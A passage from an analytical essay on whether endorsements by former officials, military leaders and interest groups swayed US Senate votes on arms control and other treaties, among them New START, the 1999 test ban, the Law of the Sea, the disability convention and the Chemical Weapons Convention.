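Their missile defence argument rested on the treaty's preamble, which noted a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and on a Russian statement at the signing. In it, Russia claimed a right to withdraw if the United States built up its defences enough to threaten Russia's nuclear forces. Kirk feared that an American president would then go slowly on defences against Iran to keep Russia in the treaty.

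Lugar (2010), in *New START Treaty*, replied that neither the preamble nor the Russian statement could create a legal obligation. Kirk feared what a cautious president might do, which no legal argument could rule out, but precedent supported Lugar. Moscow had made a similar statement about START I, yet stayed in that treaty when the United States abandoned an older agreement limiting missile defences and put interceptors in Alaska and California. Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, added that annual American spending on missile defence had grown from less than $4 billion in 1991 to nearly $10 billion in 2010.

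John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, disputed the claim of Republican support. In October he and Paula DeSutter, another former Bush official, wrote in the Washington Times that the treaty was "anything but noncontroversial". They noted that four Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee had voted against it and that the three who voted for it had expressed serious concerns. In response, *Bolton falsely suggests New START lacks GOP support*, published by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, listed retired Republicans who endorsed the treaty.

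This reply missed Bolton's point because he was writing about senators who had a vote. He turned out to be right that most Republican senators had doubts, although all three committee Republicans he mentioned eventually voted yes.

The former officials' candor about the treaty's faults made their support more believable, but it also gave opponents material to quote. Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, explained his no vote partly by quoting Baker, who had said that the new verification system did not appear "as rigorous or extensive" as the old one. Kyl quoted Rice's view that after this treaty the country should concentrate on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons rather than on further cuts with Russia.

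### The endorsements on the Senate floor

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee prepared a sheet of quotations from its witnesses, sorted by the objection they answered. A senator asked about missile defence could quote any of eight current and former officials.

Lugar opened the debate on 15 December by saying that every secretary of state or defence who had taken a public position, ten Republicans and five Democrats, favoured the treaty. Other senators repeated such lists so often that they began to get the numbers wrong. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, for example, said that four former defence secretaries supported it but named five.

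Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who had just joined the Senate, had missed the hearings. He said he would follow the strong advice of military and national security leaders, along with public opinion. For him the endorsements were clearly elite cues, because they took the place of months of testimony he had not heard. But as a Democrat, he would almost certainly have voted for the treaty without them.

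Seven of the 13 Republicans who voted yes explained their support in speeches or statements.

| Republican senator | Reasons given for voting yes | Outside figures cited |
|---|---|---|
| Lamar Alexander, Tennessee | Enough warheads would remain; money for weapons plants; inspections; no limit on missile defence | The last six Republican secretaries of state |
| Thad Cochran, Mississippi | Obama's promise on weapons plants; inspections; cooperation with Russia | The country's diplomatic and military leaders in general |
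| Susan Collins, Maine | Verifiable cuts; a promise to seek limits on tactical weapons later | None in the statement that supporters circulated |
| Johnny Isakson, Georgia | Senate conditions on missile defence and weapons plants; inspections; keeping nuclear material from terrorists | None in his closing remarks |
| Richard Lugar, Indiana | Inspections; military advice; the danger of a new arms competition | A long list that included the elder Bush |
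| Olympia Snowe, Maine | Her own study of the intelligence; inspections; money for weapons plants | Kissinger, Baker, Rice, Cohen and others |
| George Voinovich, Ohio | Inspections; support from eastern Europe; Obama's assurances on missile defence | Albright, Powell, Rice, the five secretaries and the commanders |

The other six were Robert Bennett of Utah, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, Bob Corker of Tennessee, Judd Gregg of New Hampshire, Mike Johanns of Nebraska and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Corker and Kyl had said in November that they could not support cuts without adequate attention to the weapons plants.

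Lugar announced his support in March, before the treaty was signed, so former officials cannot have persuaded him. The strongest evidence of their influence comes from Voinovich, who set out his doubts on the Senate floor on 17 November. Those doubts came largely from his long attachment to the eastern European countries that Moscow had once controlled. He then consulted Albright, Powell, Rice and others. In a December speech, archived under the misleading title *Military Construction and Veterans Affairs and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2010*, he said that some of them had technical concerns but that he kept hearing the same advice, to approve the treaty.

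Even Voinovich had other advisers, and some knew more about his particular worry, that eastern Europeans would feel abandoned. A retired American general could tell him that Russia would not gain a military advantage, but could not speak for eastern Europeans. The president of Latvia telephoned to ask for his vote, and the Bulgarian ambassador, an old acquaintance, wrote to him.

Cochran (2010), in *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*, said it would be unusual for the Senate not to respect the views of the country's diplomatic and military leaders. He also said he disliked voting on the treaty in a lame-duck session and shared several of the critics' concerns. The endorsements gave a senator in that position political cover, because he could concede the objections and still say he was deferring to people who knew more.

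Alexander also seems to have given other Republicans political cover. He ranked third in the Republican leadership, and Roll Call's *Lamar Alexander to Support START* (2010) noted that every other Republican leader in the Senate planned to vote no. Time observed that with the leadership split and moderates such as Brown already in favour, more Republicans were free to back the treaty. Nine Republicans voted to begin debate on 15 December, though Alexander voted against doing so. Eleven voted to end debate on the 21st, the day he spoke, and 13 voted for the treaty on the 22nd.

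Some of the 13 needed little protection from voters. Bennett, Gregg and Voinovich were about to leave the Senate, and Isakson and Murkowski had just won new six-year terms.

### Why most Republicans did not follow

Of the 39 Republicans who voted on New START, 26 opposed it, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. In early summer, the Ploughshares Fund said that Inhofe was the only senator of either party to have come out against the treaty. Dozens of prominent former officials had already endorsed it by then, but 25 more senators still joined Inhofe in voting no, including Kirk, who had not yet been elected at the time of the Ploughshares count.

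Support among retired Republicans was not quite as complete as it sounded. Lugar carefully limited his statement to those who had expressed an opinion. The lists that senators read out did not include Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld, both former defence secretaries with a large following among conservatives, and a conservative senator might reasonably have noticed their absence.

One pattern in the votes suggests that the endorsers may have had some influence. The seven former Republican senators who signed the Politico statement had represented Kansas, Maine, Missouri, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Tennessee and Wyoming. Six of the nine Republicans from those states who voted on the treaty supported it, compared with seven of 30 from the rest of the country. However, the numbers are small, and a state that had once elected a Republican like Rudman or William Cohen was probably more likely to elect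 another like them. Wyoming's two senators voted no even though their predecessor Alan Simpson had signed the statement.

The complaint about haste probably cost some votes. Alexander said that Democrats had "poisoned the well" and driven Republicans away by pushing through other bills in the same weeks. Kyl told the Senate that he had not urged any colleague to oppose the treaty until Democrats moved to end debate. Krepon considered such complaints an excuse for shelving the treaty, and the Senate had debated it for eight days, longer than it had spent on START I. But the complaint was not always an excuse, since Alexander made it and still voted for the treaty.

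Senators' age and experience may also have mattered. Lugar reminded his colleagues that only 21 of them had been in the Senate in 1988, when it approved Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Most of the others had never worked with Shultz or Baker in office, but they saw Kyl and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, every week.

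## When did wide support fail, and when did organised opposition block an agreement?

New START had many endorsers, but other treaties with impressive lists of supporters have failed. In 1999 the Senate rejected a ban on all nuclear tests, although the country's military chiefs supported it. In 2012 the Law of the Sea Convention did not reach a vote despite support from business groups and the Navy, and the Senate rejected a disability rights treaty that veterans' groups supported. Organised groups also fought an inspection system for biological weapons and a treaty on the arms trade, and neither came to a Senate vote on consent.

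The Law of the Sea and disability conventions can be compared with arms control treaties because they needed the same two-thirds vote, from many of the senators who had just voted on New START. Both would also have given an international body some say over American affairs, which is also an objection to treaties with international inspectors. But the first governs the use of the oceans and the second deals with discrimination, so neither is evidence of how senators weigh a general's opinion of a weapon.

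| Agreement | Arms control? | Prominent supporters | Prominent opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Yes | Military chiefs, physicists | Six former defence secretaries | Senate rejected it, 1999 |
| Biological weapons protocol | Yes | Arms control groups, European governments | Drug companies, on some points | United States rejected the draft, 2001 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | No | Chamber of Commerce, oil and telecommunications companies, the Navy | Heritage Action | 34 senators declared against it, 2012 |
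| Disability rights convention | No | Disability and veterans' groups | Home-schooling parents, religious conservatives | Five votes short, 2012 |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Yes | Human rights groups | National Rifle Association | United States signed in 2013 and renounced its signature in 2019 |

### The military chiefs and the 1999 test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have extended the 1963 ban to underground tests. President Clinton sent it to the Senate in September 1997, five months after his victory on chemical weapons. He soon had the support of four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories. The serving chairman and the heads of the four services also backed it. Arms Control Today reported that 32 Nobel laureates in physics had endorsed it. Newspapers ran more than 120 editorials in favour and fewer than ten against.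 Even the Washington Examiner's *The Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* (1999), an editorial celebrating the treaty's defeat, acknowledged that polls showed majority support.

Daryl Kimball, who directed the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers and campaigned for the treaty, writes in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that the administration made little use of this support. Jesse Helms refused to hold hearings until Clinton sent him two other agreements, on missile defence and global warming. Many people on both sides concluded that no vote was coming and put off their preparations. The White House named no one to coordinate the campaign and gave priority to enlarging NATO. Clinton's impeachment trial and the air war against Yugoslavia then took up the first half of 1999.

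In August and September Jon Kyl and James Schlesinger quietly lobbied uncommitted Republicans. Kyl later said that 34 senators had agreed to vote no by 14 September, which was enough to defeat the treaty. The Democrats did not know this. They had been demanding hearings all summer, and in late September they prepared a resolution calling for a vote by the following March. Trent Lott replied on 29 September by offering them a vote within about a week. The Democrats bargained for a few more days and accepted on 1 October. Joseph Biden reasoned that if the treaty was going to be defeated, the world should at least know who was responsible.

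Clinton began his public campaign the following week, about three weeks after Kyl had his 34 votes. The endorsements were up to 20 months old by then, but hardly anyone had used them to persuade Republicans.

Opponents also had distinguished supporters. The Center for Security Policy had organised a letter from 52 critics, and Kyl cited six former defence secretaries in the debate. A Republican who wanted political cover for a no vote could easily find it. A supporter of the treaty responded, in the Congressional Record, by citing the serving defence secretary, William Cohen, and chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Hugh Shelton. Several of the elder statesmen who later endorsed New START gave the test ban little help. According to a treaty supporter quoted in Arms Control Today, Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft may have had reservations about it, though they would have much preferred a postponement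 to a defeat.

The laboratory directors were awkward allies for the treaty's supporters. On 7 October they testified that the programme for maintaining warheads without testing would not be complete until the middle of the next decade, which opponents cited as a reason to keep testing. The next day the directors wrote that they were confident in the programme if Congress fully supported it. Kimball suspects that they had stressed its difficulties because they wanted larger budgets, not because they opposed the treaty.

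The Senate had 12 days between agreeing to a vote and holding it, so senators had little chance to sort out such questions. Lott and Kyl said that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with faults. Kimball answers that tests revealed fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Both figures could be right, because engineers might find a fault by taking a warhead apart and then want a test to check the repair. A few weeks of hearings might have established how often that happened.

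Richard Lugar, who had done much for the chemical weapons treaty, announced that he would vote against this one. He complained that many senators knew little about it and that the leadership had squeezed months of work into days. On 12 October, 62 senators asked for a postponement. At least 17 must have been Republicans, since there were only 45 Democrats. But a postponement required unanimous consent, and five Republicans, including Kyl and Helms, told Lott in his office that they would refuse it. One of the five, Bob Smith of New Hampshire, said on the floor that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty.

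Kimball blames the defeat on the rushed schedule, partisanship and Clinton's neglect. As a leader of the losing campaign, he had reason to prefer that explanation to one that faulted the treaty. In *The Real Story* (1999), Kyl says instead that the Senate simply rejected a bad treaty. That may well describe the 34 senators he had recruited by mid-September, but it fits less well with the Republicans who asked to postpone the vote. More time would have spared the treaty a humiliating defeat, but it might not have won approval, since the votes of all 62 signers would still have fallen short of two thirds.

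### Thirty-four names against the Law of the Sea

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention protects the right of ships to pass through foreign waters, gives coastal countries rights over nearby resources, and sets up an international authority to regulate mining on the deep seabed. The United States follows most of its rules but has never joined. In 2012 John Kerry, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held hearings to prepare for a vote after that November's election.

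The Law of the Sea convention's supporters looked ideal for winning over Republicans. Alaska Public Media's *Law of the Sea Opponents May Have Enough Votes to Block Ratification* (2012) lists the Chamber of Commerce (the country's largest business lobby), the American Petroleum Institute, military leaders and the secretaries of state and defence. Telecommunications companies wanted the convention's protection for undersea cables. Oil companies wanted secure legal title before drilling far offshore, and the Navy wanted navigation rights in a treaty it could invoke against other countries.

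The opponents gathered enough votes to block the treaty without having to defeat these arguments in a debate. Thirty-one Republican senators signed a letter promising to vote no. On 16 July Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire sent a second letter, and Johnny Isakson of Georgia sent another. That made 34, enough to defeat the treaty, so Kerry had no reason to call a vote. The Daily Signal, a news site founded by the Heritage Foundation, described the method as "simple math". The foundation's lobbying arm, Heritage Action (2012), said that it had led the conservative lobbying.

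A public pledge is an effective tactic because a senator who has signed one will find it embarrassing to reconsider, whatever a general or an oil executive later tells him. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, a Republican who supported the convention, said she was counting every vote very carefully and was disappointed by the latest names.

The objections were mainly about sovereignty and money. Under the convention, when a company drills more than 200 nautical miles from shore, its government must start paying an international fund after five years. The rate begins at 1 per cent of the value of production and rises by a point a year to 7 per cent. Opponents saw this as a transfer of American wealth to poorer countries. They also warned of environmental lawsuits. According to *US Will Not Join the Law of the Sea Treaty* (2012), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Portman and Ayotte doubted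 that the convention's system for settling disputes was fair and feared that judgments from one of its tribunals could be enforced in American courts.

The oil companies had considered the payments and still wanted to join, which is good evidence that the terms were commercially bearable. But their support wouldn't settle a senator's objection on principle to an international body collecting the money, because companies have no special standing on sovereignty.

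Supporters also found it hard to say what the country would lose by waiting. The chemical industry could point to a date in 1997 after which some of its exports would face new barriers. By 2012 the United States had been outside the Law of the Sea Convention for 30 years, and opponents told The Washington Times (2012) that the Navy and the merchant fleet had managed perfectly well without it. The oil companies were hoping for future projects, and nobody would notice if those projects never happened.

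Electoral politics played some part. Commentators were discussing both Portman and Ayotte as possible running mates for Mitt Romney, who would need enthusiastic conservatives in the autumn election. Electoral politics doesn't explain the position of Isakson, who had already opposed the convention in committee in 2007. According to a statement reposted by American Admiralty Books' *Naval and Merchant Marine Interest* (2012), a maritime blog, he attended all the committee's hearings in 2012 and heard nothing to change his mind.

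Isakson and another of the 34, Mike Johanns of Nebraska, had voted for New START less than two years earlier. Military leaders supported both treaties, but the Law of the Sea treaty had nothing like the inspections and Senate conditions Isakson had cited in 2010, and the Navy's support alone was evidently not enough.

### Bob Dole returns to the Senate

Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, other countries would do roughly what the United States had done in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Diplomats negotiated it under President George W. Bush, and the Obama administration signed it in 2009. More than 300 disability and veterans' organisations supported it, according to the *Statement on Senate CRPD Vote* by DREDF, a disability rights law centre. Kerry said these included "every veterans group in America".

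John McCain, whose captors in Vietnam had left him disabled, also backed the convention. On 4 December 2012 Bob Dole, who had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War, came into the chamber in a wheelchair shortly after leaving hospital. The Associated Press' *Republican opposition downs UN disability treaty* describes senators voting from their desks in an unusually solemn atmosphere. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five short of the 66 votes the treaty needed with 99 senators present. All the no votes came from Republicans, and eight Republicans voted yes.

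Global Issues' *U.N. Disabilities Treaty Rejected by U.S. Senate* (2012) reported that, after the November election, 36 Republican senators signed a letter opposing action on any treaty during the lame-duck session. Blocking approval took only 34 votes, so the signers had enough before Dole arrived. The letter also let a senator vote against disabled veterans without criticising them, by saying he objected only to the timing. Republicans had made the same complaint about New START, but had not gathered 34 signatures.

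Mike Lee of Utah and Rick Santorum, a former senator who had just run for president, led the opposition. Lee mainly objected to a committee in Geneva that would review how each country carried out the convention. He told the Senate that he and many constituents who home-schooled their children or sent them to religious schools doubted that a foreign body should decide what was best for a child in Utah. *Senate Rejects Controversial Disability Treaty*, by C-Fam, a Catholic-led group that monitors the United Nations, also cites the fear that officials would interpret the treaty to advance abortion.

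Kerry replied that the committee could only make recommendations. Lee then asked, as reported in The Hill's *Senate rejects United Nations treaty for disabled rights in a 61-38 vote*, "If this does nothing, then why would we ratify it?" Kerry said that membership would let an American sit on the committee and speak up for veterans who lived or travelled abroad. This was a reasonable answer, but the benefit was modest. Assurances that the treaty would change nothing at home made it safer to approve, but they also gave senators less reason to approve it.

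Home-schooling parents who believed the United Nations might interfere with their families had a strong reason to call their senators and remember how they voted. Supporters of the convention may have far outnumbered them, but few stood to lose anything if it failed, because most disabled Americans already had the rights in question.

Dole's visit was also less politically informative than his 1997 reversal on chemical weapons. His support for disability rights in 2012 surprised nobody because he was a disabled veteran, and he had been out of the Senate for 16 years.

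Ayotte voted for the disability convention less than five months after helping to block the Law of the Sea convention. She was evidently willing to accept a treaty with a United Nations committee when it came with no royalties or courts. This suggests that at least some Republicans who dislike international bodies will distinguish between them by their powers. An arms control inspectorate has more power than the disability committee, so its supporters would have more to explain.

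### Did drug companies sink the biological weapons protocol?

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary agreement, to fill the gap. Under the drafts, each country would declare the plants and laboratories most capable of making biological weapons. An accusation of cheating could lead to a "challenge investigation". Inspectors could also visit some declared sites without an accusation, mainly to discourage governments from hiding a weapons programme inside a legitimate plant.

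The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main trade association, objected to the visits. Its position appears in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2016), a joint paper with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) first published in August 2000. Both groups supported declarations and challenge investigations. FAS thought the visits were essential, while the industry thought their value did not justify the risk to trade secrets and companies' reputations.

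PhRMA also wanted to make challenge investigations hard to start, so it proposed requiring three quarters of the protocol's governing council to approve each one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

The industry had allies inside the government. Tucker (1998) reports in *Strengthening the BWC* that the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted less intrusive inspections, while the staff of the National Security Council wanted stronger ones. Their disagreement left American negotiators with almost nothing to say in Geneva for three years. In January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons, the secretaries of state, defence and commerce agreed on a compromise that ruled out random visits but allowed visits to clear up a doubtful declaration. PhRMA criticised even the permitted visits.

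In July 2001 the new Bush administration rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said that the text would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put military and business secrets at risk. When reporters asked whether drug companies had decided the matter, he called that incorrect. He said every agency had judged whether the protocol served American security at an acceptable cost, and that the cost to the drug industry was "a component" of that judgment (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

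James Leonard, a retired ambassador who had helped negotiate the 1972 convention, disagreed. At a briefing that November, excerpted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), he said the industry had almost certainly played a larger role than the military, which he thought had gone along. Both accounts need some caution, because Mahley was defending his government's decision and Leonard had no part in the decision and relied on what others had told him. Leonard was also speaking at an event organised by a Democratic critic of the administration.

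The Pentagon had serious reasons of its own. It ran by far the world's largest biodefence programme, and inspections might have exposed that programme's weak points. The Pentagon and the CIA were also conducting secret research that other countries might have considered a breach of the convention. In September 2000 a Pentagon official, Susan Koch, had told Congress that the protocol could be useful even though it would not reliably detect cheating. But she was defending the American negotiating position, which was more restrictive than other countries wanted. She insisted that any protocol must protect biodefence work and leave export controls alone (Washington File, *DOD Official on Status of Biological Weapons Convention*, 2000).

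The Commerce Department is harder to treat as a separate influence. Leonard said it represented the pharmaceutical industry in the government's internal debates. If he was right, its objections were largely the industry's, and counting them separately would exaggerate the opposition.

The scope of the rejection is better evidence than either man's opinion. The drug companies objected mainly to visits without an accusation. An administration acting chiefly for them could have offered to accept the protocol if other countries dropped those visits. Instead, Mahley said that the United States had looked for a way to repair the text and could not find one. Rosenberg adds in *Allergic Reaction* that industry groups were avoiding a public position on the final draft. She chaired the FAS working group on the subject and strongly supported the protocol, so she had no reason to excuse the companies.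 Yet she accused officials of encouraging the industry's complaints and then using them to hide other concerns they did not want to discuss.

The industry probably had more influence earlier, while negotiators were writing the text. The United States insisted on banning sampling during visits and on letting the host country control what inspectors saw, and both changes suited drug companies. The United States also weakened the purpose of the visits, and American officials then complained that the protocol was too weak. The companies' objections may therefore have contributed to the rejection by making inspections less useful, though the Pentagon wanted many of the same limits. The evidence suggests that the Pentagon and the administration's own doubts would have been enough to stop the protocol in 2001. An enthusiastic endorsement from the drug industry would have removed only one of the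 stated reasons for rejecting it.

### Why drug and chemical companies disagreed about similar inspections

As written, the protocol required less of drug companies than the Chemical Weapons Convention required of chemical companies. Both let managers negotiate what inspectors could see, a practice called managed access. Negotiators had copied the protocol's managed access rules almost word for word from the convention.

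| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological weapons protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Visits without an accusation | About 40 American commercial sites a year expected | The United States proposed a limit of 20 in five years |
| Sampling on those visits | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Binding limits on trade with non-members | Yes | No |
| When American industry joined the work | From 1978 | Little consultation before 1998 |
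| Trade association's view | Supported the treaty | Opposed visits without an accusation |

The American proposal would have meant an average of four visits a year across the whole country, so any given drug plant was very unlikely to be visited. But companies worried about how much a single visit could cost them.

Drug companies' secrets were more valuable than those of basic chemical makers, and easier to steal. A maker of basic chemicals uses methods that its competitors mostly know. A biotechnology company may depend on one genetically altered microbe, and a thief who takes a few living cells can grow more. Tucker reports that the DNA sequences in the microbe that produces human insulin had been valued at over $1 billion. Small makers of specialised chemicals had similar fears in 1997, but they did not run the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whereas the companies with the most secrets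 to protect were the leading members of PhRMA.

Supporting a ban on poison gas also helped chemical companies repair a damaged reputation. Drug companies, which sold medicines, had little to gain from publicly supporting a ban on germ weapons, and news of inspectors at a vaccine plant might make people suspect it of producing anthrax. That suspicion would be hard to dispel because, as Tucker notes, a plant making a vaccine against botulinum toxin first has to produce the toxin in quantity.

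A chemical company also risked losing exports if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The biological protocol had no such penalty. According to Rosenberg, its section on exports contained only guidelines, which each country could apply as it chose. A drug company would therefore have seen possible drawbacks to joining and almost none to staying out.

These differences explain much of the drug industry's hostility, but some of it came from how the government treated the industry. American diplomats had invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise them in 1978, 15 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention was signed. The drug industry first encountered inspections in 1994, when Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement with Moscow. The State Department handled the visit badly, and the industry became warier. In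 1998 the White House announced its new negotiating position without consulting PhRMA. Tucker warned at the time that this distrust could derail the protocol in the Senate. FAS blamed the Clinton administration for making little effort to recruit the industry's leaders.

Rosenberg says that European drug companies, many of them branches of the same multinationals, worked with their governments on policies that supported the protocol. Their microbes were just as valuable and easy to steal as those of the American companies. If she is right, technology alone cannot explain the American companies' position. But European governments were more committed to the protocol, and companies may have seen less point in opposing them.

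Experience with the chemical treaty should also have calmed some fears. Koch testified that the Defense Department had received more than 270 visits and inspections under the treaty, and that as far as it knew none had revealed sensitive information. This was only partly reassuring, because military sites have professional security staff and far more practice than a small biotechnology company. But the joint paper of 2000 shows that the two sides could agree on some points. It proposed an American law that would let the manager of each plant, rather than a government official, decide what inspectors could see. The industry said that such a law would ease its concerns and encourage it to support the protocol. The United States rejected the draft protocol less than a year later, so nobody found out whether the law would have been enough to win the industry's support.

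### The National Rifle Association and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to control exports of conventional weapons, from warships to rifles. It forbids a sale if the exporting country knows the buyer would use the weapons for genocide or attacks on civilians. The United States already had stricter export controls than most countries, so the treaty would have changed little for American manufacturers.

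The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest organisation of American gun owners, campaigned against the Arms Trade Treaty from the start of the negotiations. Its chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, told a United Nations conference in July 2012 that the NRA would oppose any treaty that covered civilian firearms. The NRA's main fear was that record-keeping could lead to an international register of American gun owners. The final text encourages countries to record who ultimately receives imported weapons.

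The treaty's text gives that argument little support. Its preamble affirms each country's right to regulate guns within its own borders, and it does not require countries to record recipients. Lawyers at the American Bar Association concluded in early 2013 that the proposed treaty was consistent with the constitutional right to bear arms. The NRA could still point out that negotiators had chosen to cover rifles and pistols. Treaty members could also amend the text later, so its current wording was not a complete guarantee.

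The campaign against the Arms Trade Treaty easily found votes in the Senate. In July 2012, 51 senators of both parties wrote to the administration to oppose a treaty that restricted gun rights. The next day the United States, Russia and several other countries asked for more time, and the conference ended without agreement. In March 2013 the Senate voted 53 to 46 for a budget amendment against joining. The treaty did not yet exist in final form, so this was not a vote on consent, but 53 was far more than the 34 votes needed to block it. The United Nations adopted the treaty ten days later by 154 votes to 3. Kerry, now secretary of state, signed it that September, but President Obama did not send it to the Senate until December 2016, the month after his successor was elected.

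None of this proves that the NRA changed any senator's mind. Many of the 53 came from states where gun ownership is common and would probably have opposed the treaty anyway. Some of them also opposed the Law of the Sea and disability conventions, in which the NRA had no stake. The association's influence is easier to see in the executive branch. Before the talks, American negotiators announced that they would accept no limits on gun ownership at home, and the administration later held the treaty back for more than three years after signing it.

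The NRA could do this because its members voted in every state and many of them cared more about guns than about any other subject. PhRMA had no such following and worked mainly through officials, on details that few voters would hear about. This difference was clear in April 2019, when President Trump chose the NRA's annual meeting in Indianapolis to announce that the United States was renouncing its signature of the treaty, and the audience cheered. The announcement had little practical effect, because the treaty had by then been in the Senate for more than two years without any prospect of a vote.

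## Is there evidence that outside endorsements change votes?

There is some evidence, but it is weaker than the campaigners' accounts suggest. Endorsements probably helped some senators vote for treaties they were already inclined to accept. Nobody has shown that endorsements alone won a ratification campaign.

It is hard to tell whether endorsements change votes, because no one can observe the same Senate vote without them. Former secretaries of state tend to back treaties that already look respectable, and those treaties would win many votes without their support. Presidents also recruit endorsers hardest when they are short of votes, so a long list of famous names can indicate that a treaty is in trouble. Senators' own explanations are not fully reliable, since crediting the advice of someone like Henry Kissinger looks better than admitting to holding out for a concession. Campaigners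 also wrote many of the detailed accounts, often with money from foundations that hoped to see results.

The nearest thing to an experiment is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came up for a vote twice in eight months. In September 1996 opponents had the better list of endorsers and claimed enough votes to defeat it. By April 1997 supporters had recruited Colin Powell and other commanders, and the Senate approved the same text by 74 to 26. The comparison can't isolate the commanders' effect, because much else had changed. Hungary had become the 65th country to ratify on 31 October 1996, which set the treaty to enter into force six months later. The presidential election was over, the White House had begun to campaign in earnest, and Republicans had won a series of concessions.

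### The count three days before the vote

A White House tally that Roll Call published on 21 April 1997, and that Krepon and colleagues reproduce, gives a closer look at the last few days. It counted eight Republicans as solid supporters, which left the treaty 14 votes short, and 33 as leaning or undecided. It did not list the other 14 Republicans, presumably because the White House had given up on them.

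If all 14 voted no, then 21 of the 33 doubtful senators voted yes and 12 voted no, which matches the final Republican split of 29 to 26. The treaty needed 14 of those 33 votes. As the table shows, winning 21 in three days need not have taken a great deal of persuasion.

| Republicans on 21 April | Number | Yes votes if leaners held and undecided senators split evenly | Yes votes needed for the actual result if leaners held |
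|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leaning in favour | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Undecided | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Leaning against | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Not listed | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 29 |

The treaty needed only 22 Republican votes. If every senator who was leaning had voted the way he leaned, it would have passed with three of the 12 undecided senators, and an even split among the undecided would have produced 70 votes. It received 74, only four more, which was possible without any senator who leaned against the treaty changing his mind.

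Something seems to have pushed the undecided senators in the same direction. If the leaning senators voted as they leaned, the undecided split ten to two in favour of the treaty. If those twelve had voted by coin toss, a split at least that favourable would occur only about once in 50 tries. However, senators watch one another, so a few early decisions could have influenced the rest. The tally does not give names, so some leaning senators may also have switched sides while the treaty gained more votes elsewhere.

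The timing makes it hard to credit the outside campaign. Powell and the other commanders had declared their support on 4 April, and the chemical industry had done so years earlier, yet only eight Republicans were firm on 21 April. By John Parachini's separate count, the treaty had 56 solid votes two days before the Senate decided, which implies 11 Republicans. Another 18 must have decided to support it, or at least said so publicly, after that. The new events of those two days were Bob Dole's reversal, President Clinton's letter about withdrawing from the treaty if others abused it, and Trent Lott's announcement that he would vote yes.

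On the other hand, some senators listed as undecided may have already made up their minds. Treaty critics in the Senate knew that the White House would concede more the longer they held out, and senators who were privately content with the treaty had the same reason to keep quiet. Powell may have persuaded some of them weeks earlier without the tally showing it.

The votes on the five "killer" conditions are another clue. One condition would have required the president to certify high confidence that inspectors could catch cheating, which he could not have done. It won 44 votes, but only 26 senators later voted against the treaty, so at least 18 supported a condition that would have kept the United States out and then voted to join. Lott voted for all five conditions before voting for the treaty. The endorsers had evidently not settled these senators' doubts about verification, but they may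 have made it easier to vote for the treaty despite those doubts.

### What the participants credited

The three essays by Krepon and colleagues disagree about what won the vote. Amy Smithson gives the most credit to Richard Lugar and John McCain, and quotes Joseph Biden telling the Senate that he knew the treaty would have failed without them. She says Lugar swung "several key votes" from Republicans who were not especially moderate, though she doesn't name any of these senators.

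Smithson then discusses the two groups that the treaty would affect most, the chemical industry and the military. She writes that the industry stopped critics from scaring more senators into voting no. That is plausible, but a roll call can't show which senators would otherwise have voted no. She also says that Powell, Norman Schwarzkopf and other commanders helped convince a number of senators, whose main question was whether the treaty would improve national security. She mentions the civic groups' poll and faxes only in a footnote.

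Parachini naturally gives the civic groups more credit, but he thinks they were most useful in the months before the vote, when they got the White House to take the treaty seriously. He adds that senators decided more on political grounds than on the treaty's merits, and that some who had attended many briefings gave speeches showing they still did not understand it. Briefings and expert endorsements do not seem to have taught those senators much, but could have given them political cover.

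Accounts disagree most sharply about Lott's influence. Michael Krepon writes that the treaty would probably have failed without Lott's support. Smithson says that Lott had "minimal influence" on the final vote, and several senators reported that he had not lobbied them. Conservatives were furious with him because he had not found the seven or so votes needed to defeat the treaty.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Lott was indispensable to getting a vote before the 29 April deadline, because he controlled whether the Senate held one. Once he had scheduled it, he may have changed few minds. But Smithson probably goes too far, since several Republicans had told Clinton they were waiting to see what Lott did. If Lott had opposed the treaty, some of the 11 senators leaning towards it might well have followed him.

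All three authors took part in the campaign. Krepon helped to recruit retired officers and spoke regularly with editorial writers. According to the preface, Smithson and Parachini spent "all of their waking hours" on it for months, and Smithson visited Senate offices so often that people called her the Avon Lady of the convention, after the cosmetics company's door-to-door sellers. She therefore knew first-hand what senators' staff were asking about in the last days, but her evidence about the industry and the generals comes largely from conversations in which she was arguing for the treaty.

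### Side deals as a rival explanation

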